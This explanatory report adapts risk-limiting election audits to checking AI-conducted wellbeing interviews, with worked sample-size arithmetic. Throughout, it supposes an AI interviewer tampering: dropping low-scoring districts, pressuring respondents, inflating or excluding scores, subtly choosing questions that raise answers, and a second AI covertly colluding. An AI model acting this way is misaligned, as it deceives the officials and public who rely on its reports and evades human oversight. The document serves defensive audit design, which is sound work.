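# Checking AI-conducted wellbeing interviews with human audits and parallel human interviews

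## What an AI-conducted wellbeing interview produces and where it can be altered

In an AI-conducted wellbeing interview, a software system asks a person how their life is going and turns the reply into a number. Suppose such a system telephones people enrolled in a national support programme, completes 100,000 interviews, and publishes an average life satisfaction of 7.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The government has promised to continue the programme if the average is at least 7.2, so the programme continues. The officials who make that decision have heard none of the interviews, and they would like to know whether the participants really gave answers that average 7.4.

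The average is the mean of everyone's scores. The standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of scores around the mean, is about 2 points for life satisfaction on this scale. If the 100,000 people are a random sample of everyone in the programme, chance differences in who was picked have little effect on the average. The usual measure of this effect is the standard error, which is the SD divided by the square root of the number of people. Here it is 2/√100,000, or about 0.006 points, far too small to turn a true 7.1 into a 7.4. If the published figure is wrong by that much, the cause is how the system chose people, interviewed them, or handled their answers.

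### The standard questions

British official surveys have long used four questions, answered from 0 to 10: how satisfied people are with their lives, how worthwhile they feel the things they do are, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. The OECD's updated *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (2025) keep the first two in a core set of three, alongside a rating of average pain over the past seven days. Happiness yesterday is in a longer module on feelings, which uses "worried" instead of "anxious". The guidelines reserve that module for surveys of at least 2,000 people, because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual and only a large group evens this out.

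A survey with room for a single question should ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" The phrase "these days" matters because the question is meant to measure a considered judgement of one's life, not the mood at the moment of the call. The OECD recommends publishing the mean, excluding missing answers, along with a measure of spread such as the standard deviation and the share of people who score 4 or below.

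Survey agencies should always report the mode, or how an answer was collected (in person, by telephone, on the web or, now, by an AI interviewer). The same people can answer the same question differently in different modes, which makes it harder to check one kind of interviewer against another.

### Systems already in use

A set of 100,000 interviews would be only slightly larger than one already conducted. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that a version of the company's language model Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages about what they hoped for and feared from AI, all in one week of December 2025. Anthropic announced that its next study with the same tool would look at whether Claude improves its users' lives, which would make Claude both the interviewer and the subject of the evaluation.

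Marlar and Leon, in *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing*, describe pilots of telephone versions on four continents, with more than half a million call attempts. Lang and Eskenazi (2025), in *Telephone Surveys Meet Conversational AI*, fielded a system in the United States and Peru for their own firm, 60 Decibels, with a questionnaire that included 0-to-10 items. In both their system and the one in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), speech recognition turns the respondent's voice into text, a language model generates the interviewer's next words, and speech synthesis reads them aloud.

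In most of this work, people still handle much of the process. Anthropic says that, for its interviewer, Claude drafts the interview guide and researchers finalise it, then Claude conducts the interviews and helps analyse them while researchers validate the findings. In the imagined survey, the system handles every stage. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement "AI as a workflow" and rate its risk as very high and its present use as low.

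### One answer, five steps

Tampering means any act by the AI system that moves the reported results away from what people would have said under neutral questioning. The system's training might have given it a tendency to do this, or somebody might have secretly instructed it to. An innocent error, such as a misheard word or an out-of-date phone list, is a fault that comes from neither. The two are harder to tell apart in data than to define, because innocent errors can also bias results in one direction. A check on the numbers will therefore usually reveal a problem before anyone can explain it.

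Suppose one participant, Ana, would answer 6 if a neutral interviewer asked how satisfied she is with her life, and neutral interviews with everyone in the sample would average 7.1, just short of what the programme needs. Five steps separate Ana's 6 from the published average of 7.4: who is asked, how the question is put, what the person says, what is recorded, and what is published. The extra 0.3 could come from any of them.

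**Who is asked.** Ana may never get a call, or may miss it. In Peru, 131 of the 2,539 direct calls that Lang and Eskenazi report ended in a complete interview. At that rate, 100,000 interviews would take about 1.9 million calls, and the system would constantly have to choose whom to call again. It could tamper with the result by giving up early in districts where the first answers were low. Losing 9% of people, with an average answer of 4, would raise the overall average from 7.1 to 7.4, even though every remaining interview would be genuine.

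The sample can also become biased unintentionally. A phone list may miss people who have recently moved, or Ana's daughter may pick up and answer for her. The OECD (2025) guidelines rule out answering for someone else, since only Ana can report on her own wellbeing. Researchers may also disclose a selection bias, as Anthropic does when it notes that its interviewees were active Claude users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it.

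An AI interviewer can influence a reply through the order of its questions, even if it leaves their wording intact. The OECD advises survey designers to put wellbeing questions near the start, after neutral items such as age, and never straight after questions that stir strong emotions. An interviewer that asked Ana to list everything the programme had done for her before asking about her life would be tampering with her answer. An interviewer could also change the answer by accident with a friendly paraphrase. "How are you feeling today?" sounds close to the standard question, but it asks about mood.

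The more freedom the system has, the more can go wrong. Rothschild and colleagues see little risk where it only switches between text and voice, more where it translates or paraphrases, and most where it may write its own questions. The controls are often just written instructions. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), these set the model's role, its neutrality and how it follows up, and research assistants tested it beforehand by posing as awkward respondents. Such tests are worth doing, but they cannot show how the system will behave later with real people. Changing one line of the instructions could affect all 100,000 conversations, whereas a human interviewer's bad habit affects only the interviews they conduct.

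An AI interviewer can influence what the person says. Suppose Ana first answers "six, I suppose", the system replies that most people in the programme have said eight, and she settles on seven. That is tampering, even though the recording of her saying "seven" is authentic. A warmer tone after high answers than after low ones might have the same effect more subtly. Rothschild and colleagues warn that AI interviewers may signal approval or disapproval inadvertently, in which case the shift would be an innocent error. Confusion could also cause an innocent error, because over the telephone Ana has no card showing the scale and may lose track of which end is which.

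**What is recorded.** People's answers do not always fit the response options. Marlar and Leon give the example of someone who is asked whether they felt happy most of the day yesterday and says that work made the day difficult but the evening was better. A human or AI interviewer has to interpret that answer or ask again. If Ana says "six or seven", a system that always records the higher number is tampering, as is one that changes a plain 6 to a 7. Adding one point to three in every ten records would raise the average by the whole 0.3.

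Mishearing is the most obvious unintentional error. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites error rates of around 5% of words for the best English speech recognition and nearly 11% on average for real-time transcription. Many of these errors don't affect the results of a survey with fixed answers, since few of them fall on the number itself. Software can also reject an impossible answer such as 12, but it would accept a 7 when the person said 6.

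The crudest way to tamper with the published average is to report 7.4 when the data file averages 7.1. A subtler way is to label low-scoring interviews "incomplete" so that they are excluded from the average along with answers that really are missing. A classic innocent error is to treat special codes as scores. Survey files often store a refusal as 99, and if an analyst or a program fails to remove those codes, about 330 of them among 100,000 records would raise the average by 0.3.

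The figure can also be altered after publication, because other people and other AI systems repeat it, often without its notes. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) says statistical offices should track how their statistics change when others repeat them.

### Which check reaches which step

One remedy is a record audit, in which humans check a random sample of interview records against the results that the AI published. Rothschild and colleagues point out that a reader cannot feasibly review the raw exchanges between respondents and an AI interviewer. Complete calls in the study by Lang and Eskenazi lasted seven minutes on average. At that length, listening to 100,000 interviews would take one person roughly 11,700 hours, or more than six years of full-time work, while a random sample of 300 would take 35 hours.

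The other check is to have human interviewers ask a random subsample of the same population the same questions, then compare the average answers with those from the AI interviews. Human audits and parallel interviews check different stages of the process.

| Step | Record audit | Parallel human interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asked | No. People the system never interviewed have no interview record | Only if people outside the system draw the sample |
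| How the question is put | Partly. A recording reveals changed wording, but not its effect on the answer | Yes |
| What the person says | Partly. An auditor may notice pressure, but cannot know the answer without it | Yes |
| What is recorded | Yes, if the original sound survives | Partly. A shift in the average shows up, but not the records responsible |
| What is published | Yes | Partly. A false average may stand out, but its source stays hidden |

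Auditors need the original sound because, if they receive only a transcript written by the AI system, they can only compare its score for Ana with its own account of what she said. If the system altered both to match, the audit would miss it. Audio is harder to fake consistently, though someone other than the system would still have to make and keep the recordings. The chat log of a text interview raises the same problem.

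Even flawless recordings can't show whether the second and third steps altered the result. An auditor who plays Ana's call will hear "seven", find a 7 in the file and correctly mark the record as accurate. Learning that a neutral interviewer would have got a 6 from people like her requires conducting neutral interviews. People must also be randomly assigned to interviewers, because otherwise the two groups might differ in wellbeing before the interviews begin.

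No published scheme appears to combine these two checks to detect tampering with wellbeing results. The closest is a health study that Koca outlines in a presentation for the World Bank. The study plans to compare AI and human phone calls about immunisation, partly on whether people give consistent answers to the key questions. Outside reviewers at Harvard would also rate 150 to 200 transcripts without knowing whether an AI or a human made the call. The study aims to judge how well the AI interviews people, so it sets no limit on the chance of approving a false result. Election officials have a procedure that does set such a limit, using a random sample of paper ballots.

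## How a risk-limiting election audit works

In a risk-limiting audit, people check the announced winner of an election by reading a random sample of the paper ballots. They keep sampling until the evidence for that winner is strong, or until they have counted every ballot. Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the method in 2008. In *ALPHA*, Stark (2022) counted fifteen American states whose laws required or allowed such audits. Officials in Denmark have also tried the method.

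Before risk-limiting audits, some American states had audited their elections for decades, usually by recounting a fixed share of the ballots. California counties, for instance, recount 1% of precincts. Shein and Brown (2021) point out in *Risk-Limiting Audits* that a fixed share is a weakness because officials count as many ballots after a landslide as after a near-tie. In a risk-limiting audit, the size of the sample depends on how close the contest was and on what the sampled ballots show.

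### The guarantee

A risk-limiting audit limits the chance of confirming the announced result if the announced winner did not win. Officials choose the maximum chance, called the risk limit and usually written α, before the audit starts. At a risk limit of 5%, a wrong result has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count, whose result replaces the announced one. The guarantee holds whatever made the result wrong, including a software bug, a badly configured scanner or deliberate fraud. It covers only who won, not the exact vote totals, which are practically impossible to get right.

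Lindeman and Stark (2012) warn that people sometimes mistake the risk limit for the chance that the final result is wrong. If officials announced the wrong winner in ten of 1,000 elections and audited all 1,000 at a 5% risk limit, the audits would confirm at most 0.5 wrong results on average, so nearly every confirmed result would be right. If officials had announced the wrong winner in all 1,000, the audits would confirm up to 50 results on average, all of them wrong. The risk limit is the same in both cases, but the chance that a confirmed result is wrong also depends on how often the announced winners were wrong to begin with, which the audit can't measure.

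The audit cannot overturn a correct result, because only a full hand count can change the outcome, and an accurate hand count would produce the same winner.

The audit starts from the hypothesis that the announced winner lost or tied. It ends when the sampled ballots provide strong evidence against that hypothesis, or when people have counted every ballot. A small sample that is merely consistent with the announced result isn't enough to end the audit.

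### BRAVO, one ballot at a time

The simplest and most widely tried method comes from Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*. Take a contest between two candidates, Alice and Bob, in which the machines report that Alice won 60% of the valid votes. With a 5% risk limit, the audit runs like this:

1. Start a running score, T, at 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random from all those cast, read it by hand and put it back.
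3. If the vote is for Alice, multiply T by 1.2. If it is for Bob, multiply T by 0.8. If the ballot has no valid vote, leave T alone.
4. If T has reached 20, stop and confirm that Alice won. Otherwise draw another ballot, or give up on sampling and count everything.

Each multiplier is the probability of drawing that ballot if Alice has the 60% the machines reported, divided by the probability of drawing it if the contest was a tie. This gives 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for an Alice ballot and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for a Bob ballot. T is therefore the number of times more probable the whole sample would be if the report were right than if the candidates had tied. The stopping point of 20 is 1 divided by the risk limit of 0.05.

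The audit could end after 17 ballots if all of them were for Alice, since 1.2^17 is about 22. A more typical sample includes some votes for Bob, which slow the audit down because one vote for each candidate slightly lowers T (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). After 150 ballots that split 90 to 60, in the proportion the machines reported, T is 20.5 and the audit ends. Stark simulated 1,000 audits of such a contest, and they took 149 ballots on average.

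The number of ballots an audit needs to check depends very little on how many people voted. In 2008 Californians cast 13.7 million ballots for president, and the count gave Barack Obama 61.1% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculate that a ballot-polling audit at a 10% risk limit could have confirmed his win with roughly 97 ballots. Across 255 state presidential contests from 1992 to 2008, the median expected sample under BRAVO was 307 ballots, but confirming a close win, with 52% of the vote, would take thousands.

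Election officials usually draw ballots in batches rather than one at a time, reading each whole batch before deciding whether to draw another. BRAVO keeps its guarantee when ballots are drawn this way, but it is no longer the most efficient test. In *MINERVA*, Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues therefore designed an alternative for audits that proceed in rounds.

### Why checking after every ballot is safe

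An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst runs it once, on a sample whose size they fixed beforehand. An auditor who ran that test after every ballot, and stopped at the first significant result, would have many more chances of a false alarm. If Alice and Bob had tied and the auditor kept drawing ballots forever, the auditor would eventually get a significant result showing Alice as the winner.

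T avoids this problem because, in a tied election, the next ballot is equally likely to multiply it by 1.2 or by 0.8. Those two numbers average exactly 1, so T's expected value after the next ballot equals its current value. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and never borrows. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, limits such a gambler's chance of ever holding $20 to 1 in 20, however long they play.

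To see why, suppose many gamblers each stop betting once they have $20. Fair bets leave their average wealth at $1. If more than 5% of them reached $20, the average would be above $1, because nobody can have less than $0. So at most 5% reach $20, and in a tied election at most 5% of audits ever confirm Alice as the winner.

The risk of wrongly confirming Alice's win is highest if the vote was actually tied. If she really had only 45% of the vote, the average multiplier would be 0.45 × 1.2 + 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.98, so each draw would shrink T on average. The chance of a false confirmation would then be at most 1 in 400. Ville's inequality gives this bound when applied to the square of T, whose average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.45 × 1.44 + 0.55 × 0.64) and which reaches 400 when T reaches 20. The chance is even smaller for larger errors, so the real risk is often well below the limit.

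### From votes to averages

BRAVO handles ballots that count for one candidate or the other. Many elections are more complicated. In *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (SHANGRLA), Stark (2020) put them in a common form by turning each contest into one or more claims that the average of a list of numbers is greater than 1/2.

In an election between Alice and Bob, each ballot for Alice gets a 1, each ballot for Bob gets a 0, and each ballot with no valid vote gets 1/2. If there are 5,000 ballots for Alice, 4,000 for Bob and 1,000 with no valid vote, the average is 0.55. Alice beat Bob exactly when the average is above 1/2, so an auditor can test the hypothesis that it is 1/2 or less. Stark calls the rule that assigns the numbers an assorter.

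Other voting rules need different assorters. If Alice must win two-thirds of the valid votes, a vote for her gets 0.75 instead of 1, and the average then exceeds 1/2 exactly when her share exceeds two-thirds. If voters score each candidate, the assorter uses the difference between two scores. On a scale from 0 to 5, a ballot that gives Alice 4 and Bob 1 gets (4 − 1 + 5)/10 = 0.8. These audits therefore already handle scores as well as choices, which is relevant to auditing answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

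A contest with several candidates needs one claim for each pairing of a winner with a loser, and the audit ends only when the evidence supports all of them. The chance of confirming a wrong result stays within the risk limit however many claims are tested, even though testing many claims usually raises the chance of a mistake. To confirm a wrong result, the audit would have to accept every claim, including at least one false one, and its chance of accepting that false claim is no more than the risk limit.

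The numbers must have a known upper bound. Otherwise, one enormous value among a million ordinary ones could determine the average, and an auditor would need a huge sample to rule it out. If the maximum is 1, no single ballot can shift the average much, so an error large enough to change the outcome has to affect many ballots, and a random sample is likely to include some of them.

Stark's ALPHA method fixes a different problem, which is that BRAVO uses the reported vote share to set its multipliers. Suppose the machines report 70% for Alice, but she really got 60%. BRAVO multiplies T by 1.4 for each of her ballots and by 0.6 for each of Bob's. Ten typical ballots, six for Alice and four for Bob, multiply T by about 0.98, so T tends to shrink even though she won by 20 points. In Stark's simulations of this case, at least one BRAVO audit in 1,000 needed more than 10 million ballots. ALPHA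 needed an average of between 195 and 326 ballots, depending on its settings.

ALPHA replaces the reported share with an estimate that it updates after each ballot. One simple version treats the report as if it were a number of earlier draws. With a report of 70% that counts as 100 draws, and 60 votes for Alice among the first 100 real ballots, the estimate for the next ballot is (70 + 60)/200, or 65%. When ballots go back into the pile after each draw, and the assorter gives numbers from 0 to 1, the multiplier is

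1 + λ(X − 1/2),

where X is the ballot's number and λ is the size of the bet. An estimate of 60% gives λ = 0.4 and the familiar multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, while an estimate of 65% gives 0.6 and multipliers of 1.3 and 0.7. The bet can change at every draw, provided the auditor sets it before seeing the next ballot. If the true average is 1/2, the bet is fair whatever its size, and Ville's inequality still applies. ALPHA costs little when the report is right, at 151 to 187 ballots for a true 60% against BRAVO's 149. It also allows auditors to draw without putting ballots back, or to sample separately from each county.

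Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, use the same kind of bets to produce a running estimate. After each ballot, they test every possible value of the true average and keep the range of values that the evidence has not ruled out. These ranges form a 95% confidence sequence, which means there is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average, from the first ballot to the last, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval gives that assurance only at one sample size fixed in advance. Auditors can confirm Alice's win as soon as the bottom of the range rises above 1/2, and they can keep sampling for more assurance without raising the risk.

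Some of their methods don't need reported totals. In one simulated contest where Alice had 54% of the vote, an audit that used the reported totals stopped after 1,391 ballots, and one that ignored them stopped after 1,587. A running range can also test claims other than who won, such as whether the margin was as large as officials announced.

### Polling ballots or comparing them

All the examples so far are ballot-polling audits, in which people read a sample of ballots and use it to judge who won, as in an opinion poll. In a comparison audit, the voting system first provides its own reading of every ballot, and people then check a random sample of those readings against the paper ballots.

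The important quantity in a comparison audit is the overstatement, the amount by which the machine's reading of a ballot favoured the announced winner more than the human reading did. Suppose Alice is the announced winner and the machine recorded a vote for her. If the paper shows no valid vote, the machine overstated her margin by one vote. If the paper shows a vote for Bob, it overstated her margin by two. An error in Bob's favour is an understatement, and correcting it only increases Alice's margin.

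A comparison audit needs far fewer ballots than a polling audit because checking whether the machine read a ballot correctly is much more informative than seeing one vote. A polling audit could easily draw a ballot for Bob even if Alice won, since 40% of voters chose him. In a comparison audit, that same ballot supports the reported result if the machine recorded it correctly. The machines would have to misread at least 10% of the ballots to turn a tie into a reported 20-point lead. If they had misread 10%, the chance of drawing 22 ballots without finding an error would be 0.9²², just under 10%. Lindeman and Stark's rule for a 10% risk limit requires 24 ballots, which is 4.8 divided by the margin.

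The rule gives the following sample sizes for a two-candidate contest with no invalid votes. Each is listed with the average number of ballots that Lindeman and Stark expect a polling audit to need at the same risk limit.

| Winner's share | Margin | Polling audit | Comparison audit with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 120 | 24 |
| 55% | 10% | 480 | 48 |
| 52% | 4% | 3,860 | 120 |

Halving the margin doubles the number of ballots to check in a comparison audit but roughly quadruples it in a polling audit. At a margin of 10%, each one-vote overstatement adds 14 ballots to the comparison sample, and each two-vote overstatement adds 70. A few one-vote errors are normal because voters sometimes make faint or stray marks that a scanner misreads. A two-vote error is more serious because the machine has given one candidate's vote to another.

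SHANGRLA puts comparison audits in the same form as polling audits. It gives each ballot a new number that is highest when the machine understated the winner's vote and lowest when it overstated it by two votes. With a reported margin of 20%, a correct reading scores 0.56, a one-vote overstatement 0.28 and a two-vote overstatement 0. The announced winner really won if and only if the average is above 1/2, so ALPHA and RiLACS work here without changes.

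The disadvantage is that many voting systems cannot export a reading of each ballot that officials can match to the paper. One solution is to scan the ballots again with separate software and audit those readings instead. Merced County, California, did this after its November 2011 election. The new readings gave the same winners as the official count, with a margin of 2.7% in the race for mayor. Auditors then checked 198 of the 7,120 ballots by hand and found no mismatches, which confirmed the winners at a 10% risk limit.

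### An audit in Monterey County

Stark had planned something similar for an earlier audit in Monterey County, California, after an all-mail election for one seat on the board of a water district. Voters cast 2,111 ballots, and the official count gave Brenda Lewis 1,353 votes, Thomas Mancini 742 and write-in candidates 13. Stark expected to check about 30 ballots against new scans. But on the day, the software could not process about a tenth of the scans, so he used ballot polling instead, which no one had done before in a risk-limiting audit.

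Officials had spent about five hours stamping a serial number on every ballot, and members of the public helped roll the dice that chose which ballots to read. The risk limit was 10%. Lewis had 64.18% of the valid votes, and Stark subtracted 0.1 percentage points to allow for small errors, so each vote for her multiplied T by 1.2816 and each vote for anyone else multiplied it by 0.7184. Stark would confirm her win if T rose above 9.9 and order a full hand count if it fell below 0.011.

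He expected to need 58 draws, but unusually many of the ballots drawn early were for Mancini, so he needed 92. Of these, 56 were for Lewis, 35 were for Mancini and one had no valid vote. T finished at 10.16. Three ballots came up twice, so people read 89 different ballots. The audit took about 90 minutes, including an explanation for the two members of the public who watched.

The audit confirmed that Lewis won, but it didn't test whether the machines had counted accurately. Stark notes that errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out without changing the winner. A comparison audit would have revealed such errors in the ballots it sampled.

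### What has to be in place first

In a comparison audit, the voting system must commit to its readings before anyone draws the sample. Stark compares this to auditing an expense report. An employee submits a list of expenses, then the auditor checks that it adds up and asks for a random selection of receipts. If the employee could edit the list after hearing which receipts the auditor wanted, the check would be worthless. In Merced, officials posted the new readings on a website beforehand so anyone could verify that they did not change during the audit.

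The draw has to be unpredictable and open to checking. Lindeman and Stark recommend that several people roll dice in public to produce a seed, the starting number for a published formula that generates the list of ballots. Nobody can predict the list before the roll, and afterwards anyone can run the formula and get the same list. With several people rolling, one honest participant is enough to stop the others from rigging the seed.

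Auditors also need a manifest, a list of where every ballot is and how many there are. It might show 71,026 ballots in 350 numbered batches, and the total should match the number in the election results. If the manifest leaves out a box, the ballots inside it cannot be drawn for the audit. If a listed ballot cannot be found, SHANGRLA treats it as a vote against the announced winner, so missing ballots can make an audit longer but cannot make a wrong result easier to confirm.

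A separate compliance audit must also check seals, storage records and who had access, to establish whether the ballots in the boxes are the ones that voters cast. Lindeman and Stark write that a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots.

The audit's most basic requirement is a paper record that shows what voters wanted. Election specialists call a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome. Hand-marked paper ballots meet this standard when officials keep them secure, because voters record their choices without software. A touchscreen machine with no paper fails it because the only record comes from software that may be faulty.

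Some touchscreen machines print a paper ballot for the voter to check, but this check may not catch errors. Stark cites experiments in which voters rarely checked the printout and rarely noticed errors, even when told to look. Suppose such a machine prints "Bob" for enough of Alice's supporters to change the winner, and few of them notice. Auditors could follow every step correctly, find that the paper and the machine's readings match, and confirm that Bob won.

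## Applying a risk-limiting audit to records of wellbeing interviews

An election audit tests whether the announced winner really won. A similar audit of a wellbeing survey can test whether the average score met a threshold, if a decision depends on one. In the imagined survey of 100,000 people, the government continues the programme if average life satisfaction is at least 7.2, and the AI system has published an average of 7.4. The auditors need to check only that the scores in the recordings average at least 7.2. Nobody appears to have audited wellbeing interviews this way, so the sample sizes below are calculated using election methods and haven't been tested in the field.

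### From an average to 74 recordings

Suppose for now that the programme needs an average above 7.0, a slightly lower threshold that makes the arithmetic easier. Before the audit, the system commits to a list of 100,000 scores, one for each recording, and anyone can check that the list averages 7.4. Auditors then listen to randomly drawn recordings and write down the scores they hear. The overstatement is the published score minus the auditor's score. If the list gives Ana a 7, the overstatement is 1 if the auditor hears her say 6 and −1 if the auditor hears her say 8.

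The published average is 0.4 above the threshold, so the claim is false only if the overstatement averages at least 0.4 across the whole list, or 40,000 points in total. The largest possible overstatement is 10 points, which happens when someone who said 0 is listed as a 10. At least 4,000 records, or 4% of the list, would therefore have to be wrong for the claim to be false.

If 4% of the records are wrong, a randomly drawn record has a 96% chance of being correct. The chance that 74 draws are all correct is 0.96⁷⁴, or just under 5%. If auditors check 74 recordings and every score matches, they can confirm the claim at a 5% risk limit. At seven minutes a call, listening takes about nine hours. The number of recordings to check would be the same for a survey of ten million people.

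Ek, Blom and colleagues (2025), in *Doing More With Less*, call this a mismatch-based audit. It works out the smallest number of wrong records that could make the result wrong, then tests whether the list contains fewer wrong records than that. They say one advantage is that it is easier to explain to a general audience than some other risk-limiting audits.

The 4% figure assumes that every error is as large as possible. Tampering that way would be conspicuous, because auditors who heard "zero" and saw a 10 on the list would not blame a misheard word. A system that raised scores by one point each would have to alter 40% of the records, and the chance of drawing six correct records in a row would then be under 5%.

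The sample grows as the threshold gets closer to the published average:

| Threshold | Margin | Smallest share of wrong records that could make the claim false | Recordings to check if all match | Listening time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.4 | 4% | 74 | 9 hours |
| 7.2 | 0.2 | 2% | 149 | 17 hours |
| 7.3 | 0.1 | 1% | 299 | 35 hours |

At the government's real threshold of 7.2, auditors would need 149 matching recordings. They could also ignore the published scores and average the answers they hear, as in a ballot-polling audit. But people's answers vary by about 2 points, so this would take roughly 150 recordings on average for a threshold of 7.0 and 2,400 for a threshold of 7.3.

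The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't work when all the sampled records match. If 74 overstatements are all zero, their spread is zero, so the formula gives a margin of error of zero even though nearly 4% of the list could still be wrong. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) warns about this kind of data, in which most errors are zero or small but a few can be large. The 74-record calculation avoids the problem because it relies only on the maximum possible error.

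### When some scores don't match

In a real audit, a few scores will probably differ. Auditors can handle this with the running score from the previous section, T, which starts at 1 and confirms the claim when it reaches 20. For a margin of 0.4, each recording multiplies T by

(10 − overstatement)/9.6.

If the overstatement averaged 0.4 across the list, these multipliers would average 1, so T would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

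Each matching score multiplies T by about 1.04, and 74 matching scores bring T to 20.5. A one-point overstatement multiplies T by 0.94. An audit needs 76 recordings in total if the only error it finds is a one-point overstatement, and 91 if the only error is a five-point overstatement.

A ten-point overstatement multiplies T by zero, and T then stays at zero. The auditors would have to listen to every recording or leave the result unconfirmed. They can avoid this by making smaller bets from the start. If they halve the bet, a clean audit takes 146 recordings instead of 74, but an audit with one ten-point overstatement can still finish after 180. They must choose the size of each bet before hearing the recording.

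Accounting for the size and direction of errors helps, especially when the margin is small. Ek and colleagues simulated mismatch-based audits of 100,000 records in which 1% would have to be wrong to change the result, which corresponds to a margin of 0.1 here. The audits checked an average of 312 records when there were no mismatches, 1,143 when 0.3% of the records were wrong, and 95,137 when 1% were wrong. At 1%, the audits had to check nearly every record because a mismatch-based audit treats every error as the worst possible.

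Unintentional errors in wellbeing scores are likely to be small, and some will cancel out. Suppose 1% of the scores are off by one point, half of them too high and half too low. With a margin of 0.1, auditors who account for the size of each overstatement would need to check about 300 recordings on average. They would need to check about 330 if all the errors were one point too high.

Missing recordings count as errors too. In Stark's SHANGRLA method, a missing ballot counts against the announced winner. The equivalent here is to assume that the person said 0, so a missing recording for a published 7 is a seven-point overstatement. If more than about 5.4% of the recordings are missing (0.4/7.4), the audit can't confirm an average above 7.0, however accurate the rest are. People who refuse to be recorded would count towards that 5.4%.

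Auditors also need to check the interviews that the system excluded, because it could raise the average by labelling low-scoring interviews "incomplete". They can do this by drawing from every call in which an interview began and counting how far each score is above or below 7.0, with a zero for people who gave no answer. If 25,000 calls are labelled "incomplete", the margin of 0.4 across 100,000 people becomes 0.32 across 125,000 calls, and the audit needs 93 matching recordings. If the auditors draw an "incomplete" call and hear Ana say 3, they have found a four-point overstatement.

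### Treating points like money

Financial auditors face a similar problem when they check whether a company has exaggerated its sales. They often sample transactions in proportion to their reported value, since a $10,000 sale can contain a larger exaggeration than a $10 sale. The same idea makes a wellbeing audit more efficient.

The published scores add up to 740,000 points. Suppose auditors draw one of these points at random and listen to the recording it came from, so a published 10 has ten chances of being drawn and a published 0 has none. If the claim is false, at least 40,000 of the points are ones that respondents never gave. Each draw then has at least a 5.4% chance of finding a wrong record, and auditors need 54 matching recordings instead of 74.

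*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit that estimates the share of a company's reported money that is misstated, whereas an election audit tests an announced result. The financial audit continues until the range of plausible values is narrow enough. In many of the paper's simulations, the range had to be at most 5 percentage points wide, with 95% confidence that it contained the true share. For the wellbeing survey, 5% of 740,000 points is 37,000 points, or 0.37 points per person. This kind of audit would suit a survey whose results nobody will compare with a threshold.

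The method can also use AI predictions without assuming they are accurate. Suppose a second AI system listens to all 100,000 recordings and predicts how large each overstatement is. If its predictions track the human auditors' findings, people need to check fewer recordings. If the predictions are useless, the method gradually stops using them. The statistical guarantee holds in both cases because only the human findings count as evidence. A second system that was secretly helping the first could waste the auditors' time, but it could not raise their chance of approving a false result above the risk limit.

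Shekhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated transactions, with funding from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. They also describe a version that samples records more often if the AI rates them as suspicious. That version needs a known limit on how wrong the predictions can be, so it would be a poor choice if the second system might be dishonest.

### What the human auditor checks

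So far, the auditor has only had to listen for a number. This is the easiest of three checks a person could make, and the only one that works like reading a ballot. A person could also judge whether the interviewer led the respondent towards an answer, or ask the respondent again.

Auditors should write down the score they hear before they see the published one, because seeing a 7 first makes them more likely to hear "seven" in a mumbled answer. They also need a rule for unclear answers. If a participant says "six or seven", the rule might require the AI interviewer to ask which one, and the auditor to record the lower number if it didn't ask.

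The check becomes harder if the AI infers the score from an open conversation. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that sorted people's replies into categories during a web survey of 1,800 Americans. Human coders then sorted a sample of 100 replies to each question. When the chatbot had chosen a category, most of the coders agreed with it 91% of the time on how people felt about the economy, but only 61% of the time on their preferred news source. The chatbots were based on GPT-3, a model from 2020, and newer ones would probably do better.

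A mismatch-based audit with a margin of 0.4 can succeed only if the disagreement rate is below 4%, so even the 9% on the easier question would be too high. An audit that uses the size of the errors might still succeed if the AI's scores were too low about as often as they were too high. But having the interviewer ask for a number and record the answer is simpler.

**Judging the questions.** An auditor can also listen for anything that might have pushed Ana towards a higher answer, such as a remark about what other people said. If auditors only judge whether each interview contained a leading question, they can reuse the earlier arithmetic. Finding no leading questions in 74 interviews would be strong evidence that fewer than 4% of all the interviews contained one that the auditors could recognise.

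They can't tell from this how much the leading questions changed the average, because Ana might have said "seven" anyway. To be cautious, they could treat her interview as a missing recording and count all 7 points as overstatement, but then a few such interviews could stop the audit from confirming a correct result.

People have already judged AI interviewers' questions for other purposes. In *SparkMe*, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) built a system that plans its next questions by simulating how the conversation might continue. They tested it with 70 people in seven professions. Experts in qualitative or human-centred research judged it better than a baseline system at responding to people and asking follow-up questions, but good follow-up questions aren't necessarily neutral.

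SparkMe plans its questions by scoring possible conversations on how well they cover the planned topics, whether they uncover new ones, and how much they burden the respondent. A system with similar abilities could instead choose whichever neutral-sounding question was likely to produce the highest wellbeing score. An auditor listening to a single recording might find every question reasonable. The bias might appear only when someone compared many interviews and found, for example, that the system asked "Are you sure?" after 40% of low answers and 5% of high ones.

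People often give a different answer when asked the same question a second time. If Ana is called again and her answer differs from her recorded score, that does not by itself show that anyone tampered with the first answer.

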